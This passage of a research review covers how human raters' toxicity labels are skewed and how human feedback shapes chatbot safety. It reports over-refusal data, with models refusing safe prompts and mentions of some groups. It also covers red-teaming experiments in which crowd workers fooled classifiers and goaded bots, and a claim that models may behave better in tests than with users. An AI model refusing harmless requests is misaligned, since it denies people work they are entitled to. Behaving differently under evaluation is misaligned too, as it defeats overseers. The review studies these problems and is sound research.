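A rater may judge an insult less harshly if the previous message was a death threat than if it was harmless. The clearest measurements of such order effects come from other kinds of text. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) analysed existing ratings of machine translations, among other tasks. Each batch contained 100 translations in shuffled order, but everyone who rated a batch saw the same order.

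Raters scored a translation higher when it followed a good one than when it followed a bad one. With one rater per translation, the gap was 0.18 standard deviations. Averaging 15 raters reduced it only to 0.12, because the same preceding translation had influenced all of them. On yes/no tasks the effect was reversed. A "yes" made the next answer less likely to be "yes", possibly because people expect the answers to alternate. Order effects on toxicity ratings are therefore plausible, but their direction can't be predicted from these results.

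To correct for order effects, Mathur and colleagues give each rater the comments in a separate random order. Each comment then follows different comments for different raters, so the order effects become random errors instead of a bias shared by all raters. These errors tend to cancel out when the ratings are averaged.

Tiredness is harder to isolate. In the last two of Kern and colleagues' layouts, raters went through all their tweets twice and applied each label less often when its question came second. They labelled 59.0% of tweets offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. Fatigue or familiarity with the tweets could explain this, but Kern and colleagues tested for neither. Mathur and colleagues found a change in the opposite direction among competent raters, whose order effect was weakest in the last third of a batch. Those raters seem to have needed practice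 before their standards settled. Neither study had raters work for close to a moderator's full day.

Repeated exposure to abuse may change what people tolerate. Munzert and colleagues found that people rated the second to eighth posts they saw as less hateful than the first, yet chose to delete them more often. If the same happens to moderators, a platform that tracked only their severity scores would think they were becoming more lenient when they were removing more posts. The researchers call the lower ratings desensitisation, but people may also have given the first post a high rating before they knew what the others would be like.

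They also randomly varied whether people answered questions about free speech before or after judging the posts. Judging eight posts first made participants, at least for a few minutes, about eight percentage points less likely to say that people should be able to express deeply offensive opinions.

Most research on exposure to hate doesn't measure labelling. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* reviews 55 studies, including 22 randomised experiments, but these concern the effects on individuals and communities. In *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*, participants in a brain scanner read either hostile comments about Arab and Muslim immigrants or comments on other subjects. The researchers concluded that the hostile comments impaired the brain processes people use to understand others' pain. Less empathy could make a rater miss harm, but that remains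 a guess without a study that also measures labels.

### Pay and quality checks

Some projects pay or keep raters according to how often they agree with others, which gives raters a reason to hide an unusual opinion. Suppose a rater finds a comment toxic but expects only 30% of other people to agree. If the project compares the answer with the majority of five other raters, an honest "toxic" will match only 16% of the time, compared with 84% for "not toxic". If everyone reasoned this way, the recorded share of "toxic" votes would fall from 30% to zero, and the raters would appear to agree perfectly even though 30% of them still found the comment toxic.

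There is some evidence that people answer differently when they have to predict other people's reactions. In Sap and colleagues' control group, raters said that a tweet in African-American English could offend someone in 42.5% of answers, but that it offended them personally in only 26.9%. However, imagining whether anyone might object differs somewhat from guessing a majority vote. A direct test would randomly assign some raters to fixed pay and others to a bonus for matching the majority, and ask both groups for their private opinions. Kern and colleagues paid everyone a fixed hourly wage, so their experiment can't show what a penalty would do.

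Mathur and colleagues' results show that using quality checks to exclude careless workers can reduce the order effect without removing it. In the translation task, the effect was about six times as strong among workers who failed the checks as among the best workers, but the best workers still showed it. On the yes/no tasks, it remained strong among workers who matched the experts at least 60% of the time. Checks that compare raters with one another are even less effective against a bias the raters share, because people who lean the same way confirm each other's answers.

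### Which remedies work

Adding raters averages out the effects of attention slips and of which raters were assigned to a comment. It also averages out order effects if each rater sees the comments in a different order. Correcting the other distortions requires changing the task, and researchers have tested some of those changes more thoroughly than others.

| Source of shared skew | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
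|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar dialect | Tell raters the likely dialect or background of the author | Tested: fewer flags, but accuracy unknown |
| Missing context | Show the previous comment | Tested: changes about 5% of labels |
| Vague definition | Write detailed guidelines | Tested: much higher agreement, on the guideline writers' view |
| Asking about features instead of the rule | Ask whether the text breaks the rule | Tested: models predict rule violations better |
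| Screen layout | Use several layouts | Proposed, not tested by Kern and colleagues |
| Same order for every rater | Shuffle separately for each rater | Follows from the statistics; not tested by Mathur and colleagues |
| Fatigue and repeated exposure | Shorter sessions and breaks | Not tested in these experiments |
| Rewards for matching the majority | Fixed pay | Not tested in these experiments |

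Using several layouts is a weaker remedy than shuffling. Shuffling the comments separately for each rater means that order affects every comment about equally on average. If half the raters used the layout that produced 26.8% hate speech labels and half used the one that produced 33.5%, the average would be about 30%, but there is no reason to think that average is more accurate than either figure.

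Some of the remaining disagreement comes from raters' differing values rather than a fault in the task. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish ambiguous policies, which require clearer wording, from real differences in values, which require discussion about whose view should count. They add that the two are hard to separate because clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values. A company that rewrites its guidelines until its raters agree may therefore favor some values over others without realizing it.

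## Training experiments on chatbots with human feedback

Whether raters' judgements make a chatbot safer depends on which of them carry over into its behaviour after training. The best test is to train two versions of a model that differ only in the human feedback they learn from, and give both the same prompts. Few experiments isolate the effect of feedback this well, because developers usually change several things at once. The toxicity scores also often come from a classifier that makes errors.

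### Attacks on the filter and the chatbot

In one of the earliest experiments, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They asked crowd workers for messages that the workers found offensive but the classifier marked as safe. The researchers collected 1,000 such messages, retrained the classifier on them and repeated the process twice. In the first round, workers fooled the classifier on an average of 4.56 out of five challenges, with two tries at each. By the third round, the average had fallen to 1.6.

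As a control, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier. About 18% of these contained swearwords, compared with 1–3% of the messages that had fooled the classifier. The messages that fooled it used more negation and figures of speech. The researchers then tested both classifiers on new messages from the attackers. The classifier trained on attacks scored 67.6 and the one trained on the control messages scored 41.8, on a scale that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. Both were trained on the same number of new messages, so the gain came from the kind of message people wrote.

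The gain came with more false positives on ordinary Wikipedia comments, where recall rose from 82% to 86% but precision fell from 85% to 71%. For every 1,000 offensive comments, the retrained classifier would catch about 45 more than the original but also wrongly flag about 205 more harmless comments.

Workers could also easily beat it again once they could respond to a conversation, and their average score rose to 2.89. When one speaker mentioned a love of reading, a worker replied, "reading the menu doesnt count", which is an insult only in context.

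In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers attack the chatbot instead of the filter. The workers tried to goad a bot into offensive replies and labelled each reply safe or unsafe. Three other people checked the labels. The 5,784 conversations contained about 79,000 messages, roughly 40% of them offensive. Bots wrote a third of the offensive messages.

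The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and tried two ways of using such classifiers. In the first, they ran the classifier beside the chatbot and replaced flagged replies with a stock answer or a change of subject. In the second, they changed the chatbot's training data. Wherever a classifier flagged a message or the reply to it, they replaced the reply with an invitation to discuss something else. For example, the reply to "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" became a suggestion to talk about Party City, a chain of party shops. A chatbot trained this way can run without the classifier. Deleting such exchanges instead would have left the chatbot with no example of how to answer abuse, and these models often copied the user's words.

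Xu and colleagues found the new methods safer than existing models in automatic and human evaluations, and about as engaging. But the human judgements influenced the chatbot only through a classifier, and the researchers themselves decided that a safe reply should change the subject. Raters of the flat-earth conversation disagreed about whether changing the subject is safe.

### InstructGPT with and without a polite request

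Ouyang and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version they trained with feedback from about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. To save money, they had most comparisons of outputs judged by one contractor each. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a second contractor would have reversed roughly one choice in four. The contractors still preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

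The effect on toxicity was smaller and depended on the instructions. The researchers gave the models 5,000 unfinished sentences, such as "The hazing got the team suspended for an entire year, so", and scored the endings with Perspective. They used the sentences alone, with a request for a "polite, respectful, and unbiased" ending, and with a request for "maximally biased and offensive language". The table shows toxicity scores for the largest models, where lower is better.

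| Model | No instruction | Asked to be respectful | Asked to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| Trained on contractors' example replies only | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT, trained on examples and rankings | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. It was no less toxic than GPT-3 without that request, and much more toxic when asked to be offensive. Human raters who judged the endings of 1,729 sentences also found an improvement only when the model was asked to be respectful.

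The middle row suggests that the contractors' rankings contributed little to this gain. The model trained only to imitate their example replies was about as mild as InstructGPT when asked to be respectful, and milder without instructions. The rankings mainly made the model more obedient, including to offensive requests. This makes sense, because the contractors put helpfulness first when they ranked replies for training. However, the example-only model may have scored well partly by writing very short or garbled text, since raters liked its endings least and found that they followed least well from the prompts.

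The training did not clearly reduce bias. One test used pairs of sentences that differ in a pronoun, such as a mechanic reporting that "he" or "she" had finished a repair. The researchers measured how evenly the model divided its probability between the two. An even split scores 1, an 80–20 split scores 0.72 and complete certainty scores 0. GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. With the respectful instruction, GPT-3 scored 0.796 and InstructGPT 0.696, so the trained model's split became less even when it was asked to be unbiased. But the score does not show which sentence the model rated more likely, so InstructGPT may have become more certain without becoming more stereotyped.

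Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when that could cause harm, and planned to train later models to refuse some requests. Refusal then became central to safety training, which led to a new kind of mistake.

### What harmlessness comparisons teach

The first chatbots that Bai and colleagues trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons were too cautious, but they had also learned from helpfulness data and other training. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the harmlessness data in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They trained two copies of each of three small, older models that had not been through extensive safety training, one on the helpfulness comparisons alone and the other on the full dataset. They then tested the copies on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them, such as a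 question about how to "kill" a computer program.

A third copy learned from a filtered dataset, without any example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

| Base model | Training data | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 | Full | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-2 | Filtered | 49.2% | 23.2% |
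| Pythia | Helpfulness only | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia | Full | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| Pythia | Filtered | 39.3% | 17.2% |
| OPT | Helpfulness only | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| OPT | Full | 62.5% | 26.0% |
| OPT | Filtered | 59.3% | 21.4% |

This is good evidence that people's harmlessness choices caused the refusals, because the base model and training method stayed the same. The models trained on the full dataset also over-refused, rejecting between a sixth and a third of the safe prompts. These prompts were designed to trigger mistaken refusals, so the rate on everyday requests would probably be lower.

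It is less clear whether the models had learned to recognise harm. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so an apology for not understanding the question would also count. GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs after training on the full dataset, and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness part.

The training data helps to explain this. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 conversations containing the replies that Anthropic's crowd workers had judged less harmful. In only 11.8% did the assistant decline for safety reasons or explain why the subject was harmful. In 44.5% it failed, for example by writing nonsense, repeating the question or asking for more information. In the remaining 43.7% the reply was still harmful, and workers had chosen it only because the alternative was worse. Since one researcher judged each conversation,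 another might have sorted some differently. But good refusals would still be a minority even if their true share were three times as large.

An option to reject both replies, or a separate score for whether the preferred reply was acceptable, would have let engineers tell good replies from those that were only less bad than the alternative.

Since the workers decided for themselves what was harmful, some asked for help with violent crimes, while others asked what the assistant would write with alphabet soup. The dataset doesn't record how serious each attempt was, so a silly question counts as much in training as a dangerous one.

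### Refusals that differ between groups

The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpfulness part. A model could therefore learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of harmful language, as early versions of Perspective did.

To test this, Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 50 prompts about discrimination. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people. It refused 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". People asking about discrimination against their own group would therefore be refused at very different rates depending on the group.

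Filtering out the examples with identity terms lowered these refusal rates for almost every group. On the general test, however, GPT-2's wrongful refusals fell by 11 percentage points and its correct refusals by 12. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the model refusing less often overall, rather than getting better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. The researchers used the filtering to find the cause of the gaps and do not recommend it as a remedy.

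Many developers think a chatbot can't be made safe without some over-refusal. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's work and found that half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. They argue that researchers too often use this trade-off to excuse mistakes that come from poor data. Some conflict is unavoidable, since a chatbot can't both explain how to commit a murder and refuse to. But a chatbot can be safe without refusing harmless questions because they mention Hispanic people.

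Tanwar and Atanasova looked inside reward models for the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They found that nearly half of the neurons most active on helpfulness data were also among the most active on harmlessness data. They then copied the activity of these shared neurons into a model trained on both aims. Activity from a helpfulness-only model and activity from a harmlessness-only model shifted its scores in opposite directions. The two aims thus seem to conflict within the same parts of the model, which suggests that better data might not remove the whole trade-off.

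That experiment is inconclusive because its reward models were trained on the same Anthropic data criticised in the audit. If the "harmless" examples are often failed answers, training on them would encourage a model to represent harmlessness as the opposite of helpfulness. Repeating the experiment with carefully written refusals would show how much of the conflict between the two remains.

The conflict also affects some refusals more than others. On requests for offensive content, reward models trained on both aims were correct on 87% of the items that at least one single-aim model had got right. On Do Not Answer, another set of requests that a chatbot should refuse, the figure was only 33%. Combined training therefore seems to preserve refusals of plainly abusive requests, which are the refusals that matter most for toxic language, better than some other safety judgements.

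### Minority dialects and covert prejudice

Users can see when a model wrongly refuses a request, but they may not notice if it has become worse at understanding some people. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that simple methods of reducing toxic output also reduced a model's ability to handle text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found a similar effect for African-American English and for prompts that mention minority identities. It traced the problem to toxicity datasets in which dialect features and group names often appear in text labelled "toxic".

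These experiments used filters, classifiers and related methods built on people's toxicity labels, rather than comparisons between chatbot replies.

Training chatbots on people's comparisons of replies can leave prejudice against a dialect in place. *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested language models by showing them passages in African-American English and in standard English and asking about the writers, without mentioning race. The models were also asked directly about Black people. Human feedback training made the direct answers more favourable but did not clearly reduce the negative associations with the dialect. The main comparison was between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which also differed in other ways, so it isolates the effect of feedback less well than the experiments on Anthropic's data.

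The result is consistent with what raters can see. They can penalise a reply that insults Black people, but a reply that recommends a less prestigious job to someone who writes in African-American English may look polite. To notice the prejudice, raters would need to see what the chatbot recommends when the same person writes in standard English. Ordinary comparisons don't show this, since both replies answer the same prompt.

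### One classifier as teacher and examiner

Many claims that a model has become less toxic are based on a score from Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers, set aside 18 critiques, and sorted the other 223 by how they used Perspective.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Tested it as a toxicity classifier | 83 |
| Graded language models or their prompts | 61 |
| Measured toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
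| Filtered text for training language models | 29 |

Researchers have used Perspective's scores to label training data, trained models on those labels, and then used Perspective to grade the models. Developers have also used it to remove text before training. Combining these uses is a problem because a model that shares the classifier's mistakes gets a better grade for them.

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies. Forty contain open abuse, which a toxicity classifier flags, and ten contain veiled abuse, which it misses. It also wrongly flags 50 harmless replies written in a dialect, so it counts 90 toxic replies when there are 50. If the developers then train the chatbot until the classifier flags nothing, reported toxicity falls to zero. The classifier can't detect that ten abusive replies remain or that the chatbot has stopped using the dialect.

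Human raters can provide a check independent of the classifier if they judge the finished model. Welbl and colleagues found that after strong detoxification, people often disagreed with the classifier about the replies it still scored as highly toxic. Many of those scores were false alarms, so reducing them further would have done little for safety. InstructGPT's toxicity results are more trustworthy than most because people checked a sample of Perspective's scores.

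Changes in the classifier can also alter comparisons between models. After Jigsaw retrained Perspective, researchers rescored the outputs behind a well-known toxicity ranking of 37 language models, and the order changed. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible. Their evidence for the loop comes from the survey and documented examples, and they haven't measured how much the loop has distorted published results.

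### Wrong labels and a partial cure

Careless or inconsistent labels can make a chatbot less safe even when the labelers share no prejudice. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by flipping some of the labels in three feedback datasets. They kept 5% of the training labels unflipped and used these to estimate how likely each of the other labels was to be wrong.

A simplified example shows how such a correction works. Suppose raters mark 41% of replies as unsafe. A careful check shows that they miss 10% of the unsafe replies and wrongly mark 20% of the safe ones. The true share is then

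(0.41 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.20) = 0.30

Pan and colleagues apply the same idea to the reward model's training loss, with separate error rates for each reply. If those rates are right, the random errors cancel out on average, and the reward model learns as it would from correct labels. But the rates are estimates, so the correction is imperfect.

The researchers then trained two chatbots with the resulting reward models. The table compares them with versions trained on the flipped labels without any correction. Higher scores mean a safer chatbot.

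| Chatbot | Test | Uncorrected labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3-8B | FFT | 0.287 | 0.515 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | FFT | 0.399 | 0.582 |

HarmBench tests whether a model carries out harmful requests, and FFT tests for factual errors, unfairness and toxicity. The results suggest that spending some of the rating budget on a small, carefully checked set can be worthwhile. But both tests use prompts meant to draw out bad replies, so a chatbot could also have scored better by refusing more often.

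If the people who check the trusted set share a prejudice with the other raters, the method can't correct it. The experiment used a model to decide which labels to flip, so it doesn't show how well the method would correct real raters' mistakes.

### Safety lost in later training

Many companies train a finished model further for their own purposes. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects safety. They trained two small open models, from Meta and Mistral, on ordinary questions and answers with all safety-related questions removed. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests, on subjects from hate speech to financial crime, and measured how many each model carried out.

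Further training substantially raised that share in every case, although nobody had taught the models anything harmful. The increase was much smaller when the researchers trained the Meta model on its own answers to the same questions, so the new content or style of the answers seems to matter more than retraining itself. A company that adapts a model to answer customers' questions could weaken its safety training without noticing if it doesn't repeat the safety tests afterwards.

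Chance also affected the results. The researchers repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the computer's random choices. After four passes through one dataset, the Meta model carried out 73% to 82% of the unsafe requests, depending on the run. Researchers who trained only one model with human feedback and one without could mistake a gap of that size for an effect of the feedback.

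A model that carries out more hateful requests doesn't always write more hateful text. For the requests involving hate speech, Fraser and colleagues also scored the replies with Perspective. Further training made the Mistral model's replies more toxic on average, with some extreme cases, but barely changed the average for the Meta model. Some of the Meta model's replies counted as carrying out the request even though they were essentially harmless. Judging by refusal rates can therefore overstate how much abuse users would read.

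Good test results may also not carry over to ordinary use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A current chatbot could therefore give fewer harmful replies in its makers' tests than it does with customers. The small models in the experiments above are less likely to do this, but they are also less like the chatbots most people use.

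### How much credit belongs to the raters

The experiments on Anthropic's data show the human raters' contribution most clearly, because adding their harmlessness choices raised the share of unsafe prompts refused from about 1% or less to between 44% and 63%. Those choices also caused the wrongful refusals. With InstructGPT, contractors' example replies seem to have reduced toxicity more than their rankings did, and the gain was largest when the prompt asked for a respectful reply. Attackers, labellers, a classifier and the researchers' choice of replacement replies together made Xu and colleagues' chatbots safer.

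Makers of the chatbots of 2026 may combine human comparisons with AI labellers, written principles, filtered training text and classifiers that block some requests. This makes it harder to tell how much the human raters contributed when a chatbot rarely writes abuse.

A developer could test whether human feedback makes a chatbot safer by training four versions of the same model: one with human harmlessness comparisons, one with AI comparisons, one with both and one with neither. Each version would need several training runs to separate the effect of the feedback from chance. The developer would also have to switch off the filters outside the model during the test. People who took no part in the training would then judge the replies to abusive and harmless prompts written in more than one dialect.

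## Tests of human raters, AI labellers and the two together

Language models used as AI labellers are far cheaper than human raters and spare people from reading abuse. Researchers give raters and models the same texts and compare their labels to find out what people still add. A platform can replace its raters with a model, send the raters only some of the cases, show them hints from the model, or have them check a sample of the model's labels. The evidence differs for each arrangement.

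### Models judging alone

Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, tested PaLM 2, a Google language model of the time, on 50,000 English comments that Google's own raters had judged. The raters had judged that 40,000 of these broke a policy, 10,000 each for hate speech, harassment, violent extremism and election misinformation, and had cleared the other 10,000. The researchers gave the model one policy and five comments with their verdicts, then asked it to judge a new comment. At its best, the model agreed with the raters on 90% of comments for harassment, 91% for hate speech and almost 99% for election misinformation.

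Half the comments in each test broke the policy, which made the model's flags look more reliable than they would be where violations are rarer. For hate speech, the model caught 94.8% of violations and wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless comments, so 88% of the comments it flagged were violations. In the Google queue that the researchers studied later, about nine in ten user reports were unfounded. With that mix and the same error rates, only 45% of the comments it flagged would be violations.

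The model also depended on comments that people had already rated. For each new comment, the researchers picked five of these with similar meanings as examples. When they reversed the verdict on one of the five, accuracy for hate speech fell to 88.9%.

Newer models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, tested seven models on 3,306 posts from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderators' decisions. Two of the researchers also judged posts for rudeness. The human judges agreed with each other on 83–92% of these posts, and the models agreed with them on 84–91%. Three of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Their results overlapped with those of the four commercial models, so a small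 forum could run its own labeller without sending users' posts to a company.

On rude posts where the moderators and both researchers agreed, the models were right at least 95% of the time, but leaving out disputed posts makes the test easier. The researchers also had to infer that people applied Bluesky's labels, based on most labels appearing at least a day after the post. When a provider's content filter refused to process a post, they counted the refusal as a "yes". In the test for threats, the filter refused 255 of the posts given to GPT-5, so it accounts for part of the model's score.

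Other evidence is less favourable to replacing people entirely with AI. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that, in every language studied, fully automated moderation would either remove many harmless tweets or miss a substantial share of hate speech. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38% were offensive but did not target a protected group.

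Replacing human raters with AI labellers is easier to defend for narrow rules. Thomas and colleagues found a threshold at which 99% of the comments the model flagged for election misinformation were violations, and the model still caught 97% of all such violations. No threshold reached 99% precision for hate speech or harassment.

### When the reference labels are wrong

The 91% accuracy was measured against human verdicts, so every disagreement counted as the model's mistake. To check the verdicts, Thomas and colleagues reviewed 500 of the comments themselves. Of those the raters had cleared, 8% seemed to break a policy, and another 15% couldn't be judged without the surrounding discussion, which the raters had seen. If that 8% were real violations, a perfect model would have a measured precision of about 92%, while a model that repeated all the raters' oversights would score 100%.

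The researchers also reviewed 400 comments on which the model and the raters disagreed, 100 for each policy.

| Policy | Raters right | Model right | Too little context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 43% | 49% | 8% |
| Harassment | 47% | 43% | 10% |
| Violent extremism | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| Election misinformation | 52% | 43% | 5% |

On hate speech, the model caught "88", a Nazi code, in a comment that a rater had cleared, but it missed a probable slur elsewhere. The model and the raters agreed on 91% of the comments in the hate speech test and disagreed on 8.9%, and the review suggests that only some of those disagreements were the model's errors. If the model was at fault in 43% of them and the raters in 49%, the model was wrong on 3.8% of all the comments and the raters on 4.4%. The six-point gap could easily be chance, and the researchers who did the review weren't trained policy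 raters.

Both figures leave out mistakes that the model and the raters shared, because a review of disagreements can't find them. If both misread a dialect as hostile, the error stays in the data and counts as a correct answer. Such a review also favours the model, because it can only change a label to match the model's label, which can raise the model's score but never lower it. Reviewers therefore need to recheck a random sample of the agreed cases too.

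Having new raters label the same posts again corrects careless mistakes but not a bias that the raters share. Expert review is also limited, since even the in-group raters in the study by Chance and colleagues disagreed widely about reclaimed slurs. A panel can still decide what a platform's policy says about such posts, but it is then setting the correct label rather than finding it. Nobody can therefore assess Meta's claim that its models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers without knowing who decided what counted as a mistake.

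### The word "you"

A model can agree with people fairly well overall and still make mistakes that people rarely make. Yue found that Claude Haiku 5.5 labels "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaces "you". The pattern held across the 1.25 million news comments in the study.

| Comments that the raters' majority judged non-toxic | Flagged by Haiku | Flagged by a single rater |
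|---|---|---|
| No "you" or related word | 12% | 6% |
| Four or more such words | 51% | 10% |

Comments that say "you" might be ruder in other ways, so Yue changed only the pronouns. Among clearly harmless replies deep in a thread, changing "you" to "they" reduced the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless replies raised it from 9.8% to 14.6%. Among comments that no rater had marked as toxic or insulting in any way, Haiku's flag rate rose from 8% to 43% as the number of words like "you" increased, so it does not seem to be noticing insults that raters missed. All seven language models in the study flagged harmless comments too often when they contained "you".

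This bias matters because people say "you" more often when they are replying to someone. Among harmless comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain a word like "you", compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. With each level of reply, toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points according to Haiku's labels but falls by 0.12 according to the raters'. A researcher using Haiku would conclude that conversations become more toxic as they go on. A platform using it would remove more harmless comments from people who talk to each other than from people who post without joining a conversation.

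Better prompting didn't fix the false rise, which grew when Yue told Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself, and also when the prompt included the preceding comment.

Kappa can't reveal such a pattern because it ignores where mistakes fall. Suppose comments are spread equally across seven levels, from the start of a thread to the sixth reply, and 10% of the comments at each level are toxic. Averaged over all levels, two AI labellers each catch 80% of the toxic comments and wrongly flag 8% of the harmless ones. Labeller A makes mistakes evenly across levels, while labeller B, an example from Yue, makes more at deeper levels.

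| | Labeller A | Labeller B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments flagged, start of thread | 8% | 5% |
| Harmless comments flagged, sixth reply | 8% | 11% |
| All comments flagged, start of thread | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| All comments flagged, sixth reply | 15.2% | 17.9% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The kappas are identical, but only labeller B's labels show rising toxicity. The usual statistical correction works only if the labeller's error rates are the same at every level, and here it makes the false rise larger. It divides the measured trend by the share of toxic comments the labeller catches minus the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. For Haiku that is roughly 0.65 − 0.19, or 0.46, so the false rise grows from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

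### Auditing a model with human labels

Yue's remedy is to have people label a small sample of comments. A program first predicts how likely each comment is to be toxic, using the AI labeller's scores and the comment's place in the thread. It then picks comments at random, favouring those that affect the trend most and those whose labels are hard to predict. Because each comment's chance of selection is known, the human labels can correct the predictions for the whole archive.

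An invented example shows how the correction works on a simpler question, how many of 100,000 comments are toxic. The model predicts that 2% of the 80,000 low-scoring comments and 40% of the 20,000 high-scoring ones are toxic.

| | Low-scoring comments | High-scoring comments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments predicted | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| Comments that people label | 200 (1 in 400) | 800 (1 in 25) |
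| Toxic comments predicted in the sample | 4 | 320 |
| Toxic comments that people find | 6 | 240 |
| Correction | +2 × 400 = +800 | −80 × 25 = −2,000 |

The corrected total is 9,600 + 800 − 2,000, or 8,400. A different sample would give a somewhat different total, but the errors average out to zero over many samples, even if the model's predictions are poor. Better predictions only make the estimate more precise.

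In Yue's simulated audits, about 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend. This strongly supports using people as auditors, since they would read fewer than one comment in a thousand. But the audit corrects a total or a trend, not decisions on individual comments, so it doesn't restore anything a platform has wrongly removed. It would also reproduce any prejudice in the crowd's votes.

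### Sending some cases to people

Thomas and colleagues tested routing, in which the model handles the easy cases and people handle the rest, on a live Google queue of user reports covering more than 20 policies. Over 30 days, the model and human raters both reviewed a random sample of 2,700 items. The model could have dismissed 41.5% of the items without human review, at a setting where it would have passed 95.1% of the violations on to human raters. These figures are estimates because the model's verdicts had no effect during the trial.

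If a tenth of the items were violations, the model would have dismissed about 1,120 items, including about 13 violations. Missing those violations may be acceptable in exchange for cutting the raters' workload by two fifths. But the model would have dismissed only about 46% of the harmless items, whereas it could dismiss 87% at similar recall in the earlier test on hate speech alone. This may be partly because the live trial used a single prompt for all the policies.

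Automatic removal is harder to justify than automatic dismissal. In the hate speech test, the model could have removed 61% of violations at 95% precision. In a queue where a tenth of the items are violations, precision at that threshold would be about 69%, so nearly one removal in three would be wrong.

How many posts people must review depends on the model and on how the system chooses which posts to send them. *Careful Judge* (2026) measured this on HateBench, a hate speech test set, with a target error rate of 5%. Perspective alone was wrong on 20.9% of the posts. The paper's method reached the target by sending 21.5% of posts to people, while one comparison method needed to send 54%. With the most accurate classifiers, the paper's method still sent between 15% and 22%.

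One way to choose which cases to send to people is by the model's confidence in its own answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) used this method for fact-checking and found that human raters did better than the AI on low-confidence items, so it makes sense to send them those items. The method is less useful for catching mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) therefore adds a second model, trained on human labels, to predict when the first one is wrong. People decide every case that the second model flags.

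AI-guided review reduces the need for human moderators but doesn't remove it. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* simulated this approach and found that it could prevent most engagement with hateful tweets. A large reduction in engagement required about 1,000 moderators for German tweets, and a similar reduction for Arabic tweets required at least ten times as many.

### Hints for human raters

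A model can help human raters decide cases instead of deciding them itself. In another Google trial, Thomas and colleagues highlighted the words that the model identified as most relevant to its decision. Raters' recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, with no reliable change in speed. But the raters had volunteered for the feature, and the researchers compared two weeks with highlights to the previous two weeks without them. The raters' enthusiasm for a new tool or a change in the posts could explain part of the gain.

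A randomised experiment found smaller benefits. Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023), in *BIASX*, asked 454 crowd workers to moderate 30 posts, choosing one of four actions from "allow" to "block". Some workers saw no explanation, and others saw only the name of the group that a post targeted. A third set saw GPT-3.5's explanation of what the post implied, and a fourth saw one written by the researchers. The table gives the workers' accuracy.

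| Posts | No explanation | Group name only | Machine explanation | Expert explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, toxic | 44.1% | 45.9% | 46.5% | 51.3% |
| Hard, harmless | 56.0% | 57.7% | 53.9% | 63.7% |
| Easy | 85.4% | 81.5% | 85.1% | 84.4% |
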